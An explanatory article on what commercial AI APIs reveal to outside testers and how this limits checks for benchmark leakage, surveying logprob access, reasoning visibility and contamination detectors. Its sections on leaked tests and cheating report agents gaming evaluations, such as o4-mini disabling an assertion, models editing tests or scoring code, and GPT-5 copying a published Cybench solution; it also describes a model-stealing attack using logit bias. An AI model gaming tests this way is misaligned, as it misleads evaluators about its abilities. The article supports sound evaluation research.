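# What commercial model APIs show outside testers, and how it limits checks for leaked tests and cheating

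## What an outside tester sends and gets back

Vendors, the companies that serve AI language models (whether or not they also trained them), usually offer them to developers through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the vendor's servers return a structured response. Outside testers, meaning people and organizations that evaluate a model without working for its vendor, mostly use the same interface. They see only what the vendor chooses to return, not the model as it runs. That normally includes an answer, and may include token probabilities, some account of the model's reasoning, records of the tools it used, and details of which model ran.

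These extras matter because a test score can overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the questions in training, found the answers online during the test, or earned credit in a way the test's designers did not intend. Testers have ways to check for all three, but many checks need more than the model's answer. Vendors differ in what else they return, so a check that works on one company's model may be impossible on another's.

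### Tokens, reasoning and agents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The vendor's software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. Picking a token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Many APIs have let customers reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. In 2024, when Anthropic's API still accepted the setting, the company warned that results would vary somewhat even at zero. Researchers often record a token's probability as its natural logarithm, or logprob. A token with probability 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.69, and a near-certain one has a logprob close to 0. Only some APIs return logprobs.

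Before they answer, reasoning models write out their working, the full text of which is called the raw reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI says in its developer guide *Reasoning models* that its API does not show this text, though customers pay for its tokens as output. Reasoning can make up most of what a model generates. In a sample request in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a model asked how much wood a woodchuck would chuck generated 1,035 tokens. Of these, 832 were reasoning, so the customer could read about a fifth of the output.

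An agent is a model with tools and software that lets it use them repeatedly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop to solve complex problems, such as debugging software. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write one run of an agent as a sequence:

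$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \ldots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here q is the question. Each step t has some reasoning τ, an action a (such as a web search or a command), and an observation o, which is what the action returned. The last action, a<sub>T</sub>, is the final answer.

An outside tester has q and the final answer. The vendor decides whether the tester also gets the reasoning. Access to the actions and observations in between depends on who runs the tool. The tester has a complete copy of both if their own software runs it (a client-side tool), but only what the vendor passes on if it runs on the vendor's servers (a hosted tool). Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, partly because it exposes every element of the sequence.

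### One task, step by step

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a bug that developers had already fixed in an open-source Python project. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rules. The model receives the original bug report and the code from before the fix. It must then change the code, and it passes only if the new code succeeds on a set of tests it cannot see. One problem concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username.

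To give an agent this problem, the tester's software sends a request with the model's name, the instructions and bug report, settings such as reasoning effort, and a definition of each tool. Each definition has a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Suppose the tester offers a single client-side tool, `run_command`, which runs a command in a sealed-off copy of the project. The first response might look like this, in a simplified version of OpenAI's layout with invented names and numbers.

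```json
{
  "id": "resp_01",
  "status": "completed",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11",
  "output": [
    {
      "type": "reasoning",
      "summary": "I should find the login function first.",
      "encrypted_content": "gAAAAB..."
    },
    {
      "type": "function_call",
      "call_id": "call_01",
      "name": "run_command",
      "arguments": "grep -rn 'def authenticate' django/"
    }
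  ],
  "reasoning": { "effort": "high" },
  "usage": {
    "input_tokens": 2100,
    "output_tokens": 460,
    "reasoning_tokens": 410
  }
}
```

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| `id` | Identifies this response, so that the tester can refer to it later |
| `status` | Shows whether generation finished; "completed" does not mean that the task is done |
| `model` | Names the model that the vendor reports having used |
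| `output` | Lists what the model produced, in order: reasoning, tool calls, text for the user |
| `summary` | A shortened rewriting of the raw reasoning |
| `encrypted_content` | The raw reasoning in a form that only the vendor's systems can read |
| `call_id` | Ties a tool call to the result that the tester sends back |
| `name`, `arguments` | The tool to run and the input to give it |
| `effort` | Repeats the reasoning setting that applied |
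| `usage` | Counts tokens for billing, including reasoning tokens that the tester cannot read |

At this point the model has only generated text asking for a command to be run, and the tester's software decides whether to run it. If it does, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the software then makes a second request containing the earlier material and the command's output, labelled with the same `call_id`. For reasoning models, it must also send back the reasoning items from the previous response. If these are encrypted, the software receives and returns text that the tester cannot read.

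The cycle repeats while the agent opens files, edits them and tries out its change. It ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and the tester then runs the hidden tests on the edited code. The record of the run is called a transcript, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines as a log of the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. A tester has to assemble that log from dozens of responses like the one above, so anything the vendor left out of them is also missing from the log.

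Other vendors package the same material differently. Anthropic's format has `thinking` blocks for reasoning and `tool_use` blocks for tool calls (*Messages*). Its `stop_reason` field shows why the model stopped generating (*Handling stop reasons*).

### Leaked tests and cheating

SWE-bench Verified has produced clear examples of all the problems testers look for. Training leakage, often called contamination, happens when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identifier of the Django login problem and a fragment of the bug report, and asked it to recall the fix. The model exactly reproduced the crucial line, which checks for a missing password as well as a missing username, although the fragment had mentioned only the username.

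This kind of leakage is hard to see in a normal test run, because a model that has memorised a fix and a model that works it out can make the same tool calls and submit the same code. If the vendor returns logprobs, memorised wording may stand out because the model gives it an improbably high probability. The reasoning may also reveal leakage. On another Django problem, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's raw reasoning included a recollection that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI could read that passage because it owns the model, but a customer sending the same problem through the API would not have received it.

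Search-time leakage happens when a model finds the answers online while taking the test, so it can affect even a model trained before the test existed. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old transcripts for cases of this. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install software packages, and on 2 of 498 tasks OpenAI's o3 used the connection to look up a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answer is a secret string, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the format that such strings take, and submitted the match on its next turn. The transcript had a web address in the arguments of a tool call and the answer in the tool's output. CAISI could find this because the agents were using command-line tools whose inputs and outputs were in its own logs. If the search had run on a vendor's servers,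 CAISI would have depended on the vendor's record of it.

Answers can also leak from the test environment. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench solution in a configuration file left accessible to them. The tool output would again contain the evidence, even though the agents did not search the web.

Cheating means getting credit for a task by a route its designers did not intend. In one SWE-bench task, an assertion (a line that halts the program if some condition does not hold) was failing when it should not have. The bug report suggested removing duplicate entries from the data, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion, and the hidden tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of the 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug. CAISI also quotes METR, a non-profit evaluator, on models that cheated more directly by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Edits like these appear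 in the tool calls and the submitted code, so a tester who runs the tools client-side can see them whatever the vendor returns. The tester may not see the reasoning behind an edit, which can help distinguish a deliberate shortcut from a clumsy repair.

The boundaries between these categories differ between publications. CAISI groups online lookups and leaks from the environment together as "solution contamination". AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, including a search for published solutions. By that wider definition, every model AISI tested attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to figures that The Decoder reproduces. These rates are not directly comparable with most of CAISI's figures above, which count successes rather than attempts.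 GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, but AISI left it out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it was one of two models whose full reasoning AISI could not obtain.

### One model, several routes

A tester can access a Claude model through Anthropic, which develops it, or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The tester can also use a router (sometimes called a gateway), which takes requests in one format and forwards them to whichever company serves the model. Each route has its own features and omissions.

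AISI's testing software, Inspect, has to handle all of them. AISI's *Model Providers*, the part of Inspect's documentation on connecting to models, covers nine AI companies' own APIs, three cloud services and six hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Much of it describes how these services differ. For instance, when Anthropic's safety filters decline a request, a tester can have a different Claude model answer in the same call, but only on Anthropic's own API. With that option set, a direct run may mix answers from two models, while the same run through Amazon's cloud records refusals. The tool that lets Claude operate a computer also has two versions, and the platform determines which one the newest models get.

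xAI and Meta each offer two request formats. In one, both vendors return encrypted reasoning that the tester's software can pass back on the next turn. In the other, xAI returns only a summary of the reasoning and Meta returns none. The choice of format therefore affects both what the tester can read and what the model has to work from as a task goes on.

Inspect also has to translate errors. Meta signals in three different ways that its content policy has blocked a prompt, and Inspect converts them all into one stop reason. A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text, and the tester has to recognise it from the wording. When a Gemini model generates a garbled tool call, Google returns an error code, but LiteLLM, a program that organisations use to relay requests to many vendors, reports it as a normal stop. Inspect has to recognise such turns from their structure, and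 then retries them up to three times. Otherwise, a tester could easily record that the model gave up.

Some requests fail before the model generates anything. FutureSearch's company blog post *LLM API Differences That Break Your Code* describes a schema that defines a list without stating the type of its items. Google's API rejected the schema, although it is valid under the general standard. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) notes that such a rejection is not direct evidence of the model's ability. The rejection will still lower the score if the tester's software counts it as a failed task.

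Open-weight models have the most routes of all. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies serving DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in the last quarter of 2025. They warn that an API which nominally supports a standard format can still return wrong status codes, empty error messages or fields whose layout changes. They argue for treating each service as a separate object, identified by its provider, protocol, context limit (how much text it accepts) and date of measurement, among other things, as well as by the model's name. Accuracy varies too. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, and their scores on a 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. (The caption to those results gives a wider gap, 12.5 points.)

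Whether a tester receives an open-weight model's reasoning can depend on where the host puts it in the response. OpenAI has no official way to return raw reasoning in its older Chat Completions format, because its own hosted models do not provide raw reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks hosts to follow OpenRouter, a router that also translates between companies' reasoning settings, and put the text in a field named `reasoning`. A host that does not do this may put the text somewhere the tester's software does not read.

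A tester who uses a router may also not know where a request went. OpenRouter can send consecutive requests for the same Claude model to Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so Inspect attaches a session label to keep each task with one provider. Less scrupulous services may swap the model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, using only what an ordinary customer receives. They sent questions chosen to bring out differences between models, and trained classifiers to recognise each model from features such as the correctness of its answers and the number and length of its reasoning steps. They also held 25-turn conversations to check whether early details were retained. They found that some gateways silently substituted one model for another, lost context or charged amounts that didn't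 match their published prices.

A provider can also openly substitute one model for another. DeepSeek retired the name `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026, and AISI notes that requests using it now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. A tester who ran the same script with the old name in August and October would therefore have tested two different models.

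## Token probabilities and tests for memorised questions

Several tests for training leakage look for the unusually high probabilities that models give to memorised wording. These tests need logprobs for the question the tester supplies (prompt logprobs), but commercial APIs that return logprobs usually do so only for the text the model generates (output logprobs). Outside testers can therefore run these tests on open-weight models but usually not on the leading commercial ones.

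### Perplexity and Min-K%

In a text of n tokens, the logprob of token number i depends on all the tokens before it:

$$\ell_i = \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity turns these values into one number for the whole text. It is the exponential of the average logprob with the sign reversed:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens at every step.

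Suppose a question has five tokens with logprobs of −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, −3.0 and −0.2. The average is −0.72, so the perplexity is about 2.05. The fourth token had a probability of only 5%. It might be a name or number that is hard to predict from the earlier part of the question. If its logprob were −0.3 instead, its probability would be 74% and the perplexity would fall to about 1.20.

A model that can predict an arbitrary name or number has quite possibly seen the question before. But the same detail may also appear in many texts besides the benchmark, or it may follow from a pattern. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) gives the example of a string that repeats the digits 178. Many models can continue it with near certainty, although this exact question is unlikely to have been in their training data.

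Min-K% is a score that ignores the easy tokens. If E is the k% of tokens with the lowest logprobs, then:

$$\text{Min-K\%} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \ell_i$$

With k set to 20, E contains one of the five tokens in the example, and the score moves from −3.0 to −0.3. The score is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few surprising tokens, while a memorised one may contain none.

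Neither measure has a natural cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar text. Comparing scores across vendors' models doesn't provide one either, because both measures are averages per token and, as *LLMbench* (2026) points out, models divide the same text into different tokens.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for a cut-off by comparing a benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. In many benchmarks the order of the questions is arbitrary, a property statisticians call exchangeability. A model that never saw the benchmark should therefore not systematically assign higher probability to the published order, but training on the published file may teach a model which question follows which.

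The test has five steps:

1. Divide the questions, in their published order, into consecutive groups called shards. With 1,000 questions and 50 shards, each shard has 20 questions.
2. Join the questions of a shard into one text and add up the logprobs of all its tokens.
3. Shuffle the questions within the shard and add up the logprobs again. Repeat this many times (51 in the main experiment) and take the average.
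4. Subtract the shuffled average from the total for the published order.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the differences, averaged over all the shards, are greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues proved that, for questions drawn independently from one source, the false-positive rate approaches whatever level the tester picks. Perplexity and Min-K% offer no such guarantee. The researchers also considered a simpler test that ranks the published order among m shuffled ones, but its p-value cannot fall below 1/(m+1). One of their results had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which the simpler test would have needed some 10¹¹ shuffles to match.

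To find out how much exposure the test needs to detect a leak, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with 1 to 100 copies of each of ten test sets. The test detected every set with ten or more copies but none of the three with a single copy, for which p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four open models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of leakage. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They considered this borderline because they had run many tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same method to multilingual benchmarks and flagged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on several of them.

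The guarantee holds only if the order is arbitrary. This condition can easily fail, as it did for parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The researchers had to leave out 14 subjects because the test flagged at least one of two control models: BioMedLM, which had trained only on medical abstracts and papers, and GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test also detects only word-for-word copies in the published order, so a vendor that trained on paraphrased or shuffled questions could pass it.

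The order test needs prompt logprobs. The tester supplies every word of the text, and the model generates nothing.

### CoDeC and LogProber

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, checks whether seeing one question from a benchmark helps a model predict another. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that an example usually helps if the benchmark is new to the model, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example adds nothing new and can disrupt its recall.

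For each question x, the tester first obtains the average logprob of its tokens when x stands alone. The tester then puts another question from the same benchmark in front of x and obtains the average for x again. The difference, Δ(x), is the second value minus the first. The benchmark's score is the share of its N questions for which the added example made the prediction worse:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

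About 100 questions are enough for a stable score. Zawalski and colleagues recommend treating any score above 80% as suspicious. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but very varied ones could reach 60%, so they also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models whose training data is public. They report an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a dataset from a model's training data almost always scored higher than one the model had not seen. Min-K% reached 78.5%, and average loss, which carries the same information as perplexity, reached 75.7%. The task was fairly easy, though, because the two groups of datasets differed in more than whether the model had seen them. The training datasets were sections of large text collections, while the unseen ones were benchmarks, news and websites published after the models'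 training had ended. They also found that training a model on some MMLU questions produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen, and they conclude that a high score does not prove that a particular dataset was in the training data.

LogProber examines one question at a time, keeping a running total of the logprobs of its tokens. When a model has memorised a text, it soon gives each further token a probability close to 1, and the total stops changing. LogProber sorts and sums the values to measure the area under the curve of this running total, then takes the logarithm of the result. Yax and colleagues call this the Safe Score and treat a question as probably leaked if the score is below 1, a threshold they chose because it worked in nearly all their experiments.

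The researchers first tried the Safe Score on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. On Meta's first Llama model, the seven classic puzzles averaged −0.40, while reworded versions written after the model's release averaged 2.64. After the researchers trained the model on the reworded versions, showing it each one 30 times, their average fell to −0.83.

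In later experiments with MMLU and a coding benchmark, LogProber was right more than 98% of the time. However, the MMLU training data held 100 copies of each leaked question, which is unusually many. Yax and colleagues also found that LogProber did not detect the leak when they trained a model to produce the answer to a question but not to predict the question's wording, even though the model's accuracy rose. Developers often train models this way.

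Both methods need prompt logprobs. Output logprobs would show only how confident the model was in its answer, and a model can be confident because it is good at the task.

### Which vendors return logprobs

APIs that return output logprobs can usually also list the most likely alternatives to each token, up to a maximum that varies. The table combines OpenAI's documentation with several researchers' surveys of other vendors. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared recent closed models. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, listed the limits in vendors' documentation, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counted what the APIs actually returned through OpenRouter. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions Mistral in passing.

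| Vendor | Output logprobs | Most alternatives per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow | 20 in the documentation, sometimes fewer in practice | OpenAI, November 2026; *Echoes within the Reasoning*, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | None on any Claude model | None | Hsiao, September 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro | 20 | Hsiao, September 2026 |
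| xAI | Yes | 8 | *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Yes, though some reasoning models may refuse | 20 | *Echoes within the Reasoning*, May 2026 |
| Mistral | Yes, for open models | Not stated | *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, January 2026 |
| Alibaba | Some Qwen models | 5 | *Echoes within the Reasoning*, May 2026 |

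The logprob options that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek document apply to generated text, so they don't give testers the prompt logprobs that the order test, CoDeC and LogProber require.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, tells developers to remove logprob options from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none", a setting available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same rule for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, and says the original GPT-5 models reject any request that includes these options. A tester who wants logprobs therefore can't use the mode that usually produces a model's best scores.

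Even permitted requests can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error for requests of more than one. Another later found that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The error was a generic message to try again, so a tester could easily mistake a missing feature for a temporary fault. Hsiao gives a maximum of five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, down from 20 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

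Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to this feature, lists the logprobs field in the response as always empty, and a 2025 version also lists the request for logprobs as ignored. A script written for OpenAI's models would therefore run normally on Claude but collect no logprobs. A developer called Jiri_Podivin tried Google's equivalent with Gemini 2.0 Flash and reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that it rejected the request outright.

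Access to logprobs also depends on which service a tester uses to reach a model. In January 2026, *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* obtained Gemini's logprobs through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, because the ordinary Gemini API did not return them. In the OpenRouter survey, only 23% of reachable services returned any logprobs. Among providers that did, most returned 20 alternatives for each token, but Microsoft's Azure returned five. *LLMbench* found that OpenRouter passed on logprobs for OpenAI's models but not for most of the open-weight models it offered. Testers can still get full probabilities for an open-weight model by running it themselves, if they have the hardware.

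### Why prompt logprobs disappeared

OpenAI used to provide prompt logprobs. Its older completions endpoint, the interface to GPT-3, had an `echo` option that returned the prompt together with the model's continuation, and customers who also turned on logprobs got values for both. In late 2023 OpenAI began to reject requests that combined the two options on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the newest model on that endpoint, and in January 2024 it retired the original GPT-3 models. Its chat interface never returned prompt logprobs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (December 2023) describes logprobs for output tokens only, with up to five alternatives for each, a limit OpenAI later raised to 20.

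*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gave vendors a reason to be more careful about sharing token probabilities. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list has 2,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out the length of the list, and then the matrix itself, up to a change of coordinates.

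The API did not return all the scores, but it had a setting called logit bias that let customers raise the score of any token. The researchers used it to push tokens into the list of alternatives and read their probabilities. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers reported the problem, and OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned. The change also affected leakage tests, because a tester could have used the same method to look up the probability of each word in a question.

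### What a list of 20 alternatives can show

A short list is enough when only a few answers are possible. If a model must answer with a multiple-choice letter or a yes/no verdict, the possible answers will normally all be in the top 20, and the tester can see how the model divided its probability among them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used yes/no verdicts to study GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whose API would not score text the researchers supplied. The researchers showed the model a proposed action, asked whether the context supported it, and subtracted the logprob of "no" from that of "yes". Two of their three wordings always produced both values. With the third, they discarded five cases for GPT-4o mini because "yes" or "no" was not on the list. They describe the method as weaker than scoring the action's own tokens and not equivalent to it.

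The list is less useful for measuring a model's overall uncertainty. The standard measure is entropy, which requires the probability of every token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Suppose the top 20 tokens account for 90% of the probability. The remaining 10% adds about 0.53 to the entropy if it is spread evenly over another 20 tokens, and about 1.38 if it is spread evenly over 100,000. The API's response would be the same in both cases.

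Rare tokens, which matter most for detecting memorisation, can also be missing. A token with a probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%, must appear in a list of the 20 most likely tokens, because 20 others cannot all be at least as likely. Below that threshold, it may be absent. The surprising token in the earlier example, with a logprob of −3.0 and a probability of about 5%, is just above it. With a list of five, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and the same token could easily be missing.

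In principle, a tester can rebuild prompt logprobs from output logprobs. The tester sends the first token of the question, requests one token of output, and looks for the question's second token among the alternatives. The next request contains the first two tokens, and so on, with one call per token. This is manageable for a single question, but the order test would take 2.6 million calls for 1,000 questions of 50 tokens each, tested in the published order and 51 shuffled orders.

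The results would often be unusable anyway. If the actual token is not on the list, the tester learns only that it was no more probable than the last token shown. The missing probabilities are therefore those of the least likely tokens, which determine Min-K% and influence perplexity the most. Chat models also treat half a question as a message to answer, so the probabilities may be for the first word of a reply instead of the next word of the question. Yax and colleagues suggest estimating probabilities by sampling repeatedly, but acknowledge that this costs more. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 samples.

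### How well the detectors work with full probabilities

APIs that returned more data would not solve the whole problem. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detectors on 25 models that they could run themselves, with complete access to probabilities. The models included Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data, as well as specialised medical and Polish-language models. In the main experiments, the researchers knew which datasets each model had been trained on, so they could check every verdict. Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

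One of the detectors was CoDeC. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, needs a reference set of similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. It calculates perplexity, Min-K% and related scores for both the suspect and reference texts, learns how best to combine the scores, and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more familiar. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases with no reference set. It uses a second language model to write artificial endings for the suspect texts, and checks whether familiarity scores help to separate the real endings from the artificial ones.

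Adding up the study's results by detector gives the following numbers of correct verdicts. CoDeC's inconclusive scores, between 60% and 80%, count as failures.

| Models tested | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
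| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where the reference texts came from the same source as the suspect ones. It did worse on OLMo 2, where each benchmark's test questions served as the reference for its training questions. The detector correctly flagged GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OLMo 2 had trained on. But it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, at all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style, and that the detector responded to this difference rather than to training exposure. Only 3 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases involved real training exposure, so a detector that never flagged anything would have got 15 right.

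The same method also failed to detect that any of the seven medical models had trained on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions.

With only 2,000 texts per dataset, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference produced artificial endings so unlike the real ones that a classifier could tell them apart from the text alone, which hid any sign of memorisation. Using endings from a generator trained on nearly the full datasets raised the number of correct verdicts on Pythia from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

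CoDeC flagged every Pythia dataset, including the held-out portions that the models had not trained on. This is compatible with the 99.9% that its developers reported. CoDeC can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but the held-out portions closely resembled the training data. A tester investigating a leak often has to distinguish text the model trained on from similar text it did not, because vendors may legitimately train on a benchmark's training questions but not its test questions.

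*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that studies like this one mix two kinds of failure. An audit is invalid if its reference texts do not match the suspect ones, as may have happened with MMLU and DROP. It is underpowered if it has too little data to detect the exposure that exists, as with the artificial endings. If an underpowered audit finds no leak, that result is not evidence that the benchmark is clean.

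The study is limited because its largest model had 27 billion parameters, the researchers mostly used default settings, and they did not test LogProber or the order test. Larger models tend to memorise more, which might make leaks easier to detect.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these detectors cannot replace disclosure of the training data, though CoDeC can help compare models. They ran CoDeC and LLM Dataset Inference on open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. Google's Gemma 3 had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the others, and it was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions. The researchers inferred that Gemma 3 had probably not trained on those questions, but they could not check without Google's records.

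## Leakage tests that need only the model's answers

A tester who cannot get prompt logprobs can still look for signs of training leakage in the model's answers. The tester can ask the model to complete a benchmark question or fill in a missing part, compare the model's many answers to the same question, or compare its scores on original and rewritten questions. These tests work on any API that returns text, but vendors' restrictions can weaken them.

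### Completing a benchmark question

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave models the beginning of a benchmark item and asked for the rest. In the prompt, they named the dataset and the item's split (training, validation or test), included the item's label if it had one, and told the model to match the original exactly. They drew ten random items from each split and set the temperature to zero.

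The paper tries two ways of deciding whether a dataset leaked. The first checks whether completions are significantly closer to the original when the prompt names the dataset than when it doesn't. If they are, the result is positive. The second uses GPT-4 to compare each completion with the original, and the result is positive if at least one of the ten items is an exact match or at least two are near-exact matches.

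The second rule worked better. The researchers applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 14 parts of seven datasets, and it agreed with human experts in 27 of 28 cases. It flagged GPT-4 on the test or validation parts of AG News, WNLI and XSum. However, the experts also judged completions by the same rule, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can replace a human reader, but not that the verdicts about training data were correct. A separate experiment gives better evidence that they were. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on portions of three datasets it did not seem to know, and it then reproduced at least one training item exactly from each.

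A model can also produce an exact match without having seen the item. In WNLI, the second sentence of each item replaces a pronoun in the first with a noun. One item describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and adds that "it waited at the top". GPT-4 completed it with "The cat waited at the top", exactly as in the dataset. A model that had learned only WNLI's format could have written the same sentence. Comparing this output with the output from a prompt that omits the dataset's name would not rule out this explanation, because the name can lead the model to use the format.

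Ten items are also too few to find a small leak reliably. If 5% of a test set had leaked, a random sample of ten would include a leaked item only about 40% of the time.

### Guessing a hidden wrong option

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Testset Slot Guessing for multiple-choice questions. The tester shows the model a question, its correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, then asks for the missing option. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so a model that supplies the hidden one word for word may well have seen the question. Another version hides an important word in the question instead.

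The researchers first removed questions with easily guessed options, such as yes/no questions and questions with two very similar options. They then compared how often different models supplied the exact wording, without setting a threshold for a positive result. On MMLU, ChatGPT did so 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%, compared with 0% for Llama 2 13B and 1% for Mistral 7B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, no model exceeded 2%. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, its rate rose to nearly 100%.

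But some wrong options are predictable. One question asked which option was not a nonstate actor that threatened the United States, and ChatGPT correctly supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". A model could guess that from the subject alone. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three models guessed far fewer hidden options on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, though they still got a small percentage right. Testers need a baseline from new questions like these to interpret a score.

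Hidden words in questions are often easier to guess. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, removed the longest content word from each of 513 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o restored it in 62% of cases. They compared this with the rate for picking words at random, about 0.002%, but the rest of a sentence usually narrows the choice much more than that. They also counted a hidden answer option as recalled if the model got half its tokens right. By these standards, six models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average, although they reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14% of the time. The results for DeepSeek-R1 look faulty. It answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, against 68% for DeepSeek-V3, and never restored a hidden word, which suggests that the software misread its answers.

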